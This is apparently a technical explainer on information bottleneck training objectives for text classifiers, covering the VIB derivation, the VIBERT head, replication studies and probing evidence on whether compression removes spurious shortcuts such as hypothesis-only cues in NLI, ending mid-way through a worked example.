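# Information bottleneck objectives for text classifiers that resist spurious correlations

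## Shortcuts in text classifiers and how a bottleneck head works

A text classifier assigns labels to text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. It learns from labelled examples, and training rewards it for using any cue that predicts the label in those examples, whether or not the cue relates to the text's meaning. An information bottleneck is a training objective that adds a penalty for every bit of information the classifier keeps about its input. Researchers have added such objectives to text classifiers, hoping that the penalty will make them discard superficial cues and keep the meaning.

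Text classifiers can learn superficial cues from film reviews. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a word-counting classifier on sentences from reviews and examined the words with the largest weights. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" pushed the prediction towards positive, but so did "spielberg". Many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews, so his name predicts a positive review even though it expresses no opinion. On the negative side, the name of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal carried more weight than the word "failure". Relying on these names doesn't reduce accuracy on held-out reviews from the same collection, where they go with the same verdicts, but it does make the classifier less accurate on reviews of a bad Spielberg film.

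The link between Spielberg's name and praise is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general. A *shortcut* is an input feature that a classifier uses because of a spurious correlation. A *core feature* is one whose link to the label holds wherever the task is the same. To tell the two kinds of feature apart, Wang and Culotta look for a near-identical sentence with a different word in the same slot and check whether the label changes. Replacing "refreshing" with "rare" tends to flip the label, while replacing "spielberg" with "kevin" does not.

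*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more formal definition, which also applies to text classifiers although the paper is about choosing algorithms. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in deployment it adds none. Which features are core and which are spurious depends on the task. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) includes a test on Amazon book reviews where the label is whether a review is helpful and the misleading cue is the star rating. Sentiment, the core feature for an ordinary review classifier, is therefore the shortcut in this test.

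Shortcuts are common, but a model does not always learn a spurious correlation in its training data as a shortcut, so each model has to be tested. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, the word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that one cannot tell from this figure alone whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. They test for reliance by editing the cue out of a text while preserving its meaning, then measuring how much the predicted probability changes. The language model BERT depended on nine of ten candidate surface patterns, and its close relative RoBERTa depended on six. The same procedure found no pattern that the model exploited on sentiment data.

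A classifier can learn a shortcut from a small share of its training data. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted one actor's name in positive film reviews and another's in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the sentiment. The names appeared in 0.3% of about 25,000 training reviews. At test time, swapping the name from the negative reviews into positive ones cut accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, and swapping the name from the positive reviews into negative ones cut it from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review that contained the name tied to the opposite sentiment.

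### Where the head sits

These classifiers usually start from a pretrained encoder, a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to turn a passage into a list of numbers. BERT-Base, a common choice in this literature, has about 110 million adjustable parameters and produces 768 numbers per passage. An output layer multiplies those numbers by a matrix of weights and converts the results into one probability per label. A second round of training, called fine-tuning, then runs labelled texts through the encoder and output layer. For each text, it computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label, and adjusts every parameter in both parts slightly to lower this loss.

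The encoder's 768 numbers have to be useful for any task, so they hold a lot of information about topic, names, grammar and style that is irrelevant to the task at hand. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, argue that with few labelled examples, fine-tuning doesn't reliably separate the relevant information from the rest and ends up fitting accidental correlations. Their model VIBERT applies the information bottleneck, which others had already used in parsing and summarisation, to fine-tuning on small datasets. It inserts a small module between the encoder and the output layer. The module turns the encoder's representation into a shorter, noisy vector z, and the output layer receives only z. Such a module, trained with an information bottleneck objective, is a *bottleneck head*.

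### The information bottleneck loss

The charge for information needs a unit. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = E[ log p(a,b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ]

where E stands for the average over the joint distribution of A and B. It is zero when the two are independent. With logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits, with natural logarithms in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive. A cue that always gives the label away then carries one bit about it, while a cue that points to the right label 90% of the time, whichever way it points, carries about 0.53 bits.

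Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used this quantity to say what it means for a summary to be a good one. Their opening example is speech. A transcript is far smaller than the sound recording, yet it keeps everything about the words, and it counts as a good summary only because somebody has decided that the words are what matters. So they asked for two variables, the signal X and a second variable Y that defines relevance, and looked for a representation Z that keeps as little as possible about X for a given amount of information about Y. For a classifier, X is the text and Y the label, and the loss to minimise is

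β·I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y)

A larger compression weight β penalizes information about the input more heavily, so the model compresses more. Tishby and colleagues put the weight on the other term, so their β is the reciprocal of this one. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) documents that later papers used both conventions. All values of β below use the form given above.

The loss is simple to write down but hard to compute. The original algorithm requires finite tables of known probabilities, and there is an exact solution when all the variables are jointly Gaussian. The text of film reviews doesn't come close to meeting either condition.

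### From the ideal loss to a trainable one

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made the loss usable in neural networks by replacing each of its two terms with a bound that a network can evaluate. The result is the *variational information bottleneck*, or VIB. The derivation needs one assumption, that the network computes z from the text alone and never peeks at the label. It also needs one tool, the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution p lies from another distribution r:

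KL(p ‖ r) = E[ ln p(z)/r(z) ], with the average taken under p

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

Take the compression term. Written out, I(X;Z) is the average of ln p(z|x)/p(z). The top of the fraction is the encoder, which the designer has built and can evaluate. The bottom, p(z), is the distribution of z pooled over all possible texts, and computing it would mean averaging over every text there could be. Alemi and colleagues put a simple stand-in r(z), the *prior*, in its place. Because KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) cannot be negative, ln r(z) is on average no larger than ln p(z), and so the swap can only make the total bigger:

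I(X;Z) ≤ E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ]

This is an upper bound on the information z carries about the text. It exceeds the true value by exactly KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)), so it is tight when the distribution of z over all texts matches the prior r(z).

The prediction term works the same way in the opposite direction. I(Z;Y) equals H(Y), the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything, plus the average of ln p(y|z). Nobody knows the true p(y|z), the chance of each label given z, so a trainable classifier q(y|z) takes its place. By the same inequality the replacement can only lower the average:

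I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[ ln q(y|z) ]

H(Y) depends on the labels and not on the network, so training can ignore it. What remains, with its sign turned round, is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Putting the pieces together gives the VIB loss:

L = E[ −ln q(y|z) ] + β·E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ]

Both replacements can only increase the loss, so L is an upper bound on the ideal loss, up to the constant H(Y), and lowering L lowers that bound. In practice, the averages are taken over the training texts because they are the only texts available.

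It remains to choose the distributions. For each text the head outputs K means μ and K standard deviations σ, one pair for each dimension of z, and draws z from the corresponding bell curves. (K is the *bottleneck size*.) The usual prior is a standard normal distribution in every dimension, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With these choices the KL term has a closed form, a sum over the K dimensions:

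KL = Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Training uses gradients, which cannot pass through a random draw. The standard solution is the *reparameterisation trick*, which draws ε from a standard normal distribution and computes z = μ + σ·ε. This z is as random as before, but the randomness now comes from ε, which is treated as an input, and z is a smooth function of μ and σ. A single draw per text gives a gradient that is correct on average.

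The noise is needed only during training, so the simplest procedure at test time is to set z to its mean μ. Alemi and colleagues instead averaged the predictions over 12 draws of z. When they repeated their tests of robustness to adversarial images with the noise switched off, the results did not noticeably change.

The whole head fits in a few lines:

```
# f: pretrained encoder    A, B: small networks    C: linear output layer

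h     = f(text)                     # the encoder's representation
mu    = A(h)                        # K means
sigma = softplus(B(h))              # K standard deviations, always positive

if training:
    eps = K draws from N(0, 1)
    z   = mu + sigma * eps
else:
    z   = mu

p     = softmax(C(z))               # one probability per label
kl    = 0.5 * sum(mu^2 + sigma^2 - 1 - ln(sigma^2))
loss  = -ln(p[correct label]) + beta * kl
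# in training: average the loss over a batch, then update f, A, B and C
```

Softplus is the function ln(1 + eˣ), which turns any number into a positive one. Training with a bottleneck head differs from ordinary fine-tuning only in the narrower vector, the noise and the last term of the loss.

### What one feature costs

Some arithmetic shows how the charge works. Suppose one dimension of z records some feature of a review, and that for a given text the head sets the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.5. The KL cost of that dimension is

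½(1² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.25) = ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats

Of this, 0.5 nats come from moving the mean away from zero and 0.318 from making the value more precise than the prior. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds 0 nats and carries no information about the text.

Suppose that knowing the feature raises the probability of the correct label from 0.8 to 0.9. Cross-entropy then falls from −ln 0.8 = 0.223 to −ln 0.9 = 0.105, a drop of 0.118 nats. Keeping the feature lowers the total loss as long as the penalty, β × 0.818, is less than 0.118, which means β must be below about 0.144. Above that, the total loss is lower if the dimension carries only noise.

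Training would settle on values close to these for a signal this clear. The output layer can rescale z, so only the ratio of μ to σ matters, and the penalty for a ratio of 2 is lowest when the mean is about 0.894 and the standard deviation about 0.447. That penalty is 0.805 nats, only slightly below 0.818. The example also shows that the upper bound is somewhat loose. If the feature is binary, with half the reviews at mean 1 and the other half at −1, the penalty is 0.818 nats for every review, although the dimension can hold at most 0.693 nats about the text. The penalty is higher because the pooled values of z form two humps, while the prior has one.

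The head weighs how much a feature reduces the training loss against the penalty for encoding it, regardless of what the feature means. A director's name that reduced the loss by 0.118 nats on the training set would therefore survive up to the same β as a word of real praise. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) notes that compression may even discard robust features and keep simpler spurious ones.

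### Setting the compression weight

When β is too small, the penalty on precision is so weak that training drives the noise σ towards zero. The head then becomes an ordinary deterministic layer, and nothing prevents it from memorising details of the training set. Alemi and colleagues saw this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, where at low β the error on test images rose above the error on training images.

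When β is too large, z carries no information about the text. The head can always reduce the information penalty to zero by setting every mean to 0 and every standard deviation to 1 for every text. This becomes the best solution once keeping information would add more to the penalty than it removes from the classification loss. The output layer then receives pure noise and can only guess from the overall label frequencies. On the digits, error rose sharply once β passed roughly 0.01, where z held less than 3.3 bits about the image, too little to tell ten classes apart.

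Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, worked out how large β can be before the empty representation becomes the best solution. Since z depends on the text alone, it cannot hold more information about the label than about the text, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z). At β = 1 or above, the ideal loss therefore cannot drop below zero, the value the empty representation already achieves. In practice the threshold is lower and depends on how noisy the labels are. When Wu and colleagues trained VIB models to tell zeros from ones with 20% of the labels flipped at random, the models learned nothing until β fell below about 0.31. With a high rate of label noise, the threshold could drop to around 0.002. They also showed that the threshold is set by the largest group of examples that is typical of the data, has a confident label, and belongs to a class that is rare elsewhere.

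A penalty between these extremes helps, at least on images. Alemi and colleagues' lowest error on the digits was 1.13%, at β = 0.001, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck. On ImageNet, a benchmark of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, they trained a head on the stored outputs of an existing network. With β = 0, the head kept over 10,000 bits per image and reached 78.87% accuracy. With β = 0.01, it kept about 45 bits and reached 80.12%, slightly below the original network's 80.4% but with far less information.

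These weights are much smaller than the 0.144 of the worked example. At β = 0.001, a feature that uses 0.818 nats is worth keeping if it lowers the prediction loss by even a thousandth of a nat. For text, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues searched lower still, starting from values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ and raising β with each pass through the data. Weights this small preserve any strong cue, spurious or not, and remove the thousands of bits of detail that contribute almost nothing on the training set. If such mild compression does remove a shortcut, it is probably because the model had other features that made the shortcut nearly redundant.

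*VIB is Half Bayes* (Alemi, Morningstar and colleagues, 2020) derives the same loss without mentioning compression, as a guard against overfitting in the spirit of Bayesian statistics. A training set contains a limited number of inputs and usually only one label for each. In this derivation, the KL term protects against overfitting to the particular labels that were sampled, but not to the particular inputs. If the Spielberg films in a collection of reviews all happen to be good, that looks more like an accident of which inputs were sampled. On this reading, the theory gives no particular reason to expect a bottleneck to filter out the correlation.

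### Two related objectives

The *conditional entropy bottleneck*, or CEB, changes what the head pays for. The charge in VIB falls on all information about the input, including the part that identifies the label, so the loss penalises and rewards the same information at once. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, charges only for what is left over once the label is known:

I(X;Z|Y) − γ·I(Z;Y)

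Here I(X;Z|Y) is the information that z contains about the text beyond what the label accounts for, and it equals I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y). Substituting this shows that the two ideal objectives are equivalent when β = 1/(γ+1), so γ = 1 corresponds to β = ½.

The trainable versions differ in what they measure each text against. VIB uses one prior r(z) for every text, while CEB learns a separate target distribution b(z|y) for each label, which Fischer calls the backward encoder. If all positive reviews produce the mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.5 from the earlier example, the target for "positive" will come to match them, and the penalty for that dimension will fall from 0.818 nats to zero. A review is penalized only for differing from others with the same label. The leftover information has a minimum of zero, so the designer can judge from the remaining penalty how far the head is from the ideal.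 However, a shortcut that coincides perfectly with the label in the training data adds no information beyond the label, so CEB would not penalize it either. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) still uses CEB, in a method for image classifiers that have to work on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

*Label smoothing* is older and much simpler, and most people who use it do not think of it as a bottleneck. Instead of giving the correct label a target probability of 1, it takes a share α of that probability and spreads it equally over all labels, including the correct one. With two labels and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The model, the loss function and the rest of the training code do not change.

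Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, interprets this as compression of the model's output. The representation is the predicted label itself, drawn from the probabilities that the model assigns. The label-smoothing loss then splits into a cross-entropy term and a KL term that pulls the output towards the uniform distribution, much as the VIB loss pulls z towards its prior. The match is close but not exact, because the KL divergence runs in the opposite direction and the logarithm and the average change places in the cross-entropy term. Kudo proves that varying α from 0 to 1 still traces out the best possible trade-offs between compression and prediction on the training set, assuming that the model is flexible enough to fit any set of outputs and that no input appears with two different labels. The second assumption fails when annotators disagree about the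 same item, and on a set of images with multiple human labels, Kudo found solutions that did better than label smoothing on the bottleneck objective.

The proof covers only the network's output, so experiments are needed to tell whether the hidden layers discard anything. Kudo pasted handwritten digits over photographs, trained networks to classify the photographs, and then tried to identify the digits from the last hidden layer. With label smoothing, much less information about the digits was recoverable, but accuracy on the photographs did not significantly improve. In another test, each image contained a whole digit and scattered fragments of the same digit, which are informative but redundant once the whole is visible. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the prediction showed that the ordinary network responded to the fragments and the smoothed one to the whole digit. Their accuracy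 was almost the same, at 97.99% and 98.05%. All of these experiments used images, and Kudo does not claim that label smoothing outperforms VIB. But label smoothing takes only one line of code, so it is a sensible baseline for testing whether a bottleneck head on a text classifier is worth the added complexity.

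## VIBERT: a bottleneck head tested on natural language inference

VIBERT established the use of bottleneck heads on pretrained text classifiers in 2021, and its results come from models of BERT's generation. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues claimed that the head reduces overfitting when labelled examples are scarce. They also claimed that it makes a classifier less dependent on shortcuts, so that it does better on data from other sources. They tested this on natural language inference, a task whose shortcuts other researchers had already documented in detail.

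### A label that leaks into half the input

The MNLI sentence pairs described earlier are an example of natural language inference (NLI). The first sentence in each pair is the *premise*, the second is the *hypothesis*, and the label is "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". For example, the premise "Two women are playing chess in a park" entails "Two people are playing a game", contradicts "Nobody is in the park", and is neutral toward "The women are sisters". The usual training datasets are SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs, and MNLI, with about 430,000 pairs from several genres of text.

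A model can often label a pair correctly without reading the premise, though this should be impossible. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, reached 61.6% accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of model given both sentences. Guessing gives 33.3% because the three labels are equally common.

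The leak comes from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the data. They received a premise and had to invent a hypothesis for each label, and the quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. Of the ten words in SNLI hypotheses that most strongly predict contradiction, four express negation or absence: "nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty". Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, cite this as a typical *hypothesis-only bias*. A classifier that relies on such words has learned a shortcut, because the people who write another dataset may not share these habits.

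*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* concludes that researchers should measure SNLI models against a baseline of 61.6% rather than 33.3%. That baseline is probably too strict, because a model that reads both sentences may get the easy pairs right for a good reason. Still, the figure shows how much training can reward a model for ignoring the premise.

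Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expected compression to help because a classifier would need many shallow features to predict as well as it could from a few deep ones that relate the premise to the hypothesis. A shallow feature, such as the presence of "nobody", helps predict the label for only some of the pairs. The KL term penalizes all the information in z, so a strongly penalized head should keep the few deep features and drop the many shallow ones. The argument is weaker for a single cue that takes little information to encode and is highly predictive.

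VIBERT also has the practical advantage that nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand or train a second model to capture it. The same three researchers had proposed debiased focal loss in 2020, which trains a second model on the suspect features, such as the hypothesis alone, and reduces the weight of every training pair for which that model gives the correct label a high probability. With an exponent of 2, a pair gets a weight of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the hypothesis-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 0.49 if the probability is 0.3. Debiased focal loss works only if somebody can specify which features the second model should use, or can make that model weak enough to learn little except shortcuts.

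### Gains on small training sets

Trained on 200 IMDB film reviews, BERT classified 78.96% of the test reviews correctly and VIBERT 83.05%. The advantage shrank as the training set grew and was small by 6,000 examples. VIBERT also gained 1.43 points on MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 2.60 points on RTE, an older and much smaller entailment dataset.

Other researchers have since repeated the in-domain tests, with less impressive results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Low-Resource Fine-Tuning with Multi-View Compressed Representations*, ran the released VIBERT code with the released settings. On 200 IMDB examples their plain BERT scored 79.01%, almost exactly the original baseline, but their VIBERT scored only 79.63%. They averaged the results for training sets of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 examples:

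| Test set | BERT | VIBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 61.61 | 62.17 | +0.56 |
| MNLI, genres seen in training | 48.67 | 47.26 | −1.41 |
| MNLI, other genres | 49.55 | 48.83 | −0.72 |
| IMDB | 79.11 | 79.90 | +0.79 |
| Yelp reviews | 45.33 | 44.46 | −0.87 |

Much of the loss on MNLI comes from the runs with 1,000 examples, where accuracy fell from 58.58% to 52.40% on the familiar genres. On IMDB, ordinary dropout, which randomly zeroes elements of the hidden representation during training, scored 80.42%, slightly better than VIBERT.

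This re-run is not conclusive. Liu and colleagues were promoting their own method, and VIBERT was one of the baselines it had to beat. They also averaged over only three runs. At 200 IMDB examples, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 4.3 points for BERT and 2.8 for VIBERT, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 3 points. With that much error, a true gain of 4 points could easily have been measured as 0.6, or the reverse.

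*A Differential Entropy Estimator for Training Neural Networks* (2022) reports a more favourable re-run, with ten runs per model. VIBERT beat BERT by 0.9 and 1.7 points on the two measures for MRPC and by 1.5 points on RTE (70.9% against 69.4% accuracy). On STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, the gains were 0.8 and 0.7 points. Together, the two re-runs suggest that the head gives a small improvement on some small datasets and that the original IMDB result was somewhat lucky.

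### The extra layer and the penalty

The compression argument concerns only the noise and the penalty that a bottleneck head adds. The head also adds layers and narrows the vector, and these changes might help by themselves. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore also trained VIBERT with β = 0, which keeps the extra layers but removes the penalty on information.

This version gained 0.77 of the 1.43 points on MRPC and 1.70 of the 2.60 points on RTE, so over half of the improvement on each came from the small extra network. The penalty accounts for the other 0.66 and 0.90 points, which is not much more than chance variation, since BERT's MRPC scores had standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.9 points in the ten-run comparison.

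In the code that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues released, the option that sets β to zero is called "deterministic", which suggests that it turns off the noise as well as the penalty. If so, the remaining points could come from either the noise or the penalty, since adding random noise is a common way to reduce overfitting even without a penalty on information.

Liu and colleagues showed that narrowing the hidden representation can help even without a prior or a KL penalty. They insert small networks between BERT's layers that compress the representation to 128, 256 or 512 numbers and then expand it back to full size. During training, about half of the passes use one of these networks, chosen at random, and the rest skip them. The finished classifier runs without them. With the networks after the first layer, average accuracy over the small training sets was 81.41% on IMDB and 63.73% on SNLI,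 better than both BERT and VIBERT. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method might also reduce shortcut learning, but they measured accuracy on the same datasets that the training examples came from, where shortcuts still work.

The form of the penalty does make a difference, however. *A Differential Entropy Estimator for Training Neural Networks* keeps VIBERT's architecture and replaces only the estimate of I(X;Z). Accuracy on RTE ranged from 69.0%, slightly worse than plain BERT, to 72.3% with the paper's own estimator, KNIFE. If the improvement came only from the extra layers, these variants should have scored closer together. A badly estimated penalty can apparently cancel the benefit of the layers, and a better one can add to it.

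The in-domain ablation may also understate the penalty's effect on robustness. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, a plain projection to fewer dimensions preserved accuracy but failed to filter out the artifacts of translated text, while the variational bottleneck was more robust than either the projection or plain noise. That paper uses a more elaborate objective on a different task, but its results suggest that the extra layers may not account for the same share of the gain on data from another source as they do on MRPC and RTE.

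### Transfer to other datasets

The transfer test is more directly relevant to shortcuts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT and VIBERT on 6,000 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested them on 15 other datasets. VIBERT scored an average of 5.51 points higher than BERT after training on SNLI and 3.83 points higher after training on MNLI.

At 6,000 examples, VIBERT had lost most of its advantage on test data from the same source. If the head only prevented ordinary overfitting, its advantage on other sources should also be small. A head that discards cues peculiar to SNLI would instead make little difference on SNLI and produce a clear gain elsewhere. This contrast between SNLI and other sources is the best evidence in the VIBERT results for the shortcut explanation.

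However, an average over 15 datasets measures reliance on shortcuts only indirectly, because the datasets differ from SNLI in topics, sentence length and labeling conventions as well as in shortcuts. "Hard" subsets are more informative. The hard part of MNLI, for example, consists of pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so a model that reads only the hypothesis should do badly on it. A gain there is better evidence of reduced reliance on hypothesis-only cues than an equal gain on a dataset that differs from SNLI in many ways. MNLI's held-out genres are less useful for this purpose, since crowd workers wrote those hypotheses under the same instructions as the training hypotheses, and probably with the same habits.

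The more serious problem is that the researchers selected hyperparameters separately for each target, using that target's own development data. VIBERT has two hyperparameters that plain BERT lacks, the bottleneck size K and the compression weight β, so the researchers had more configurations to choose from for VIBERT. A configuration can do well on a target's development data by luck, and it then tends to do well on the test data too, because both come from the same source.

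A model's accuracy on HANS can depend heavily on the random seed. HANS is a challenge set for NLI in which every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment fails on pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT on MNLI five times, changing only the seed. Its accuracy on non-entailed pairs of this kind averaged 38.9%, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points.

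HANS is an extreme case, and most transfer sets vary less. But if ten equally good configurations of a model vary in accuracy on some target with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the ten will on average score about 3 points above the mean. A baseline with fewer configurations gains less from this selection. The VIBERT paper's gains of 5.51 and 3.83 points are too large and cover too many datasets to attribute to selection with any confidence, but selection could plausibly account for part of them.

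Because K and β were selected on the target dataset, the test shows only that some setting of the head usually transfers well to a given dataset. Finding that setting requires labelled examples from the dataset, which could instead be added to the training data. A classifier meant for unfamiliar text needs a β that can be chosen before the text arrives. The natural test would be to fix K and β on SNLI's development data and then run all 15 targets with those settings. However, SNLI's development data contains the same shortcuts as its training data, so it gives no reason to prefer a setting that removes them.

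### Looking for the shortcut inside the model

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested directly for hypothesis-only cues, because better transfer does not prove that they are gone. They froze the encoder of a model trained on full SNLI pairs, gave it only the hypotheses, and trained a new classifier to predict the labels from its output. The new classifier scored 53.73% on SNLI's development data with BERT's encoder and 36.65% with VIBERT's, which is about 3 points above guessing.

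A classifier trained in this way on a frozen model is a *probe*. The simplest explanation for the large drop is that compression removed most of what the hypothesis alone reveals about the label, but a low probe score can have more mundane causes.

One is the noise in z. A dimension might have a mean of 0.1 when the hypothesis contains a negation and −0.1 when it does not, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean separates the two cases perfectly, but a guess based on a single noisy draw is right only 54% of the time. If the probe learns from noisy draws while the finished classifier uses the mean, as in the head described earlier, the probe will make the cue look almost absent even though it is still there. The output layer also trains on noisy draws and may well learn to give such a dimension little weight, but the probe score cannot confirm that it does.

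The missing premise is another possible cause. VIBERT's head was trained to compress sentence pairs, never a hypothesis alone. If z mainly encodes how the two sentences relate, it may be nearly the same for every hypothesis without a premise. That would be a good sign about the features in z, but it would leave open how much "nobody" affects the prediction when a premise is present. However, BERT's encoder received the same unfamiliar input, and the probe still found plenty of information in its output.

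In the same year, Mendelson and Belinkov published findings that seem to conflict with those of VIBERT, which Belinkov also co-wrote. They trained probes to detect whether a hypothesis contained a negative word, whether all of its words occurred in the premise, and whether it was a subsequence of the premise, as "The pilot laughed" is of "The nurse beside the pilot laughed". They found that these biases were usually easier to extract from debiased BERT models than from ordinary fine-tuned ones.

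Mendelson and Belinkov's measure is more sensitive than accuracy. It is the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's labels without the model's representations, divided by the number needed when the receiver has those representations and learns from them as the labels arrive. A higher ratio means that the property is easier to extract. After training on MNLI, the ratio for the subsequence cue was 3.2 for ordinary BERT and 4.7 for a model trained with debiased focal loss. Yet on the HANS pairs where that cue misleads, the debiased model's accuracy was 57.6%, against 6.5% for ordinary BERT. When they strengthened the debiasing by raising the exponent in the loss, the bias became even easier to extract. In six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, more robust models had more extractable bias.

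These results do not contradict VIBERT's low probe score, because Mendelson and Belinkov tested three methods without a bottleneck: debiased focal loss, product of experts and confidence regularisation. A product of experts multiplies the predictions of the main model and a weak, biased model during training, so learning what the biased model has already learned does little to lower the main model's loss. Confidence regularisation trains the main model to match a teacher model that has been made less confident on the examples a biased model classifies easily. All three methods act on the predictions, whereas the KL penalty acts directly on the representation. A model may even have to represent a cue clearly to correct for it.

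Debiasing also does not always increase extractability. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) uses the same probes and finds that its own method, DCT, makes several biases harder to extract at once, while every other debiasing method it compares makes them easier to extract on MNLI. Mendelson and Belinkov also found two exceptions, both models trained on SNLI that became more robust without making the bias easier to extract.

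The dispute does undermine the step from a clean representation to a robust classifier. *DBR* (2025) reports that, after training on MNLI, HANS accuracy was 62.4% for ordinary BERT, 68.5% for product of experts and 68.3% for DCT. Of the last two methods, one makes the bias easier to extract and the other makes it harder, yet their scores differ by only 0.2 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK provides another case. Its mitigation stage uses Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last classification layer, on data balanced so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The layers below keep whatever they encode about word overlap and negation, but the procedure still raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points. A classifier can evidently learn not to use a shortcut that its representation still encodes.

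VIBERT's 36.65% is therefore weaker support for the shortcut explanation than it first appears, even if z no longer contains the cues. It would be more informative to test whether the model uses the cues, as Ravuru and Srivastava do for BERT by editing them. Running their test on VIBERT at several values of β, including zero, would show whether the penalty reduces reliance on "nobody" in pairs that have a premise.

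### Later comparisons

Later work on debiasing NLI models rarely includes VIBERT. The comparison in *DBR* covers eight earlier methods, none of which uses a bottleneck. The best of the eight reached 68.7% on HANS, but its accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell from 84.5% to 81.8%. DBR's best version reached 68.6% with no drop on ordinary MNLI data, and raised accuracy on the hard part of MNLI from 77.0% to 78.8%. Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 comparison on HANS has no bottleneck method either. The published numbers do not clearly show where a bottleneck head would rank. VIBERT's transfer gains of 5.51 and 3.83 points come from models trained on 6,000 examples, so they are not comparable with gains on HANS from models trained on all of MNLI.

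Henderson, the third author of VIBERT, later co-wrote *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Models with NVIB for Improved Generalisation* (Fehr, Baia and colleagues, 2025). Its method moves the bottleneck from a head on top of the encoder into the attention mechanism, the part of the network that determines which pieces of the input to combine. The stated aim is again to keep fine-tuning from picking up spurious correlations with noisy and superficial features.

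Fehr and colleagues report small gains. For predicting missing links in a knowledge graph, their main ranking score rose from 0.164 to 0.167, while dropout gave 0.162. For rating the quality of recorded speech, the correlation with the correct scores rose from 0.80 to 0.83, but dropout also reached 0.83. For identifying spoken languages, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.90 to 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The text experiment used BERT-Tiny to detect toxic comments, and its reported benefit was sparser attention. None of the experiments repeats VIBERT's transfer test on NLI.

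## When compression removes a shortcut and when it keeps it

VIBERT's results do not settle whether an information penalty removes shortcuts in general or only under favourable conditions. An example small enough to work out exactly suggests that removal depends on how well the shortcut and the core feature each predict the label in the training data.

### One keyword and one core feature

Suppose that half of all film reviews are positive and that a classifier can read two yes-or-no features. The core feature C is whether the reviewer recommends the film. The shortcut S is whether a certain keyword appears, such as a director's name. The head can keep neither feature, S alone, C alone or both, and it adds no noise. Because the code is deterministic, I(X;Z) is the entropy of z, the average number of bits needed to write z down. The table shows how many bits each choice keeps and how much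 it helps predict the label in three kinds of training data.

| Training data | Kept in z | Bits about the text | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| C always matches the label, S matches 90% of the time | C | 1 | 1 |
| | S | 1 | 0.531 |
| | both | 1.469 | 1 |
| C and S both always match the label | C, S or both | 1 | 1 |
| S matches 95% of the time, C 90%, independently given the label | S | 1 | 0.714 |
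| | C | 1 | 0.531 |
| | both | 1.584 | 0.829 |

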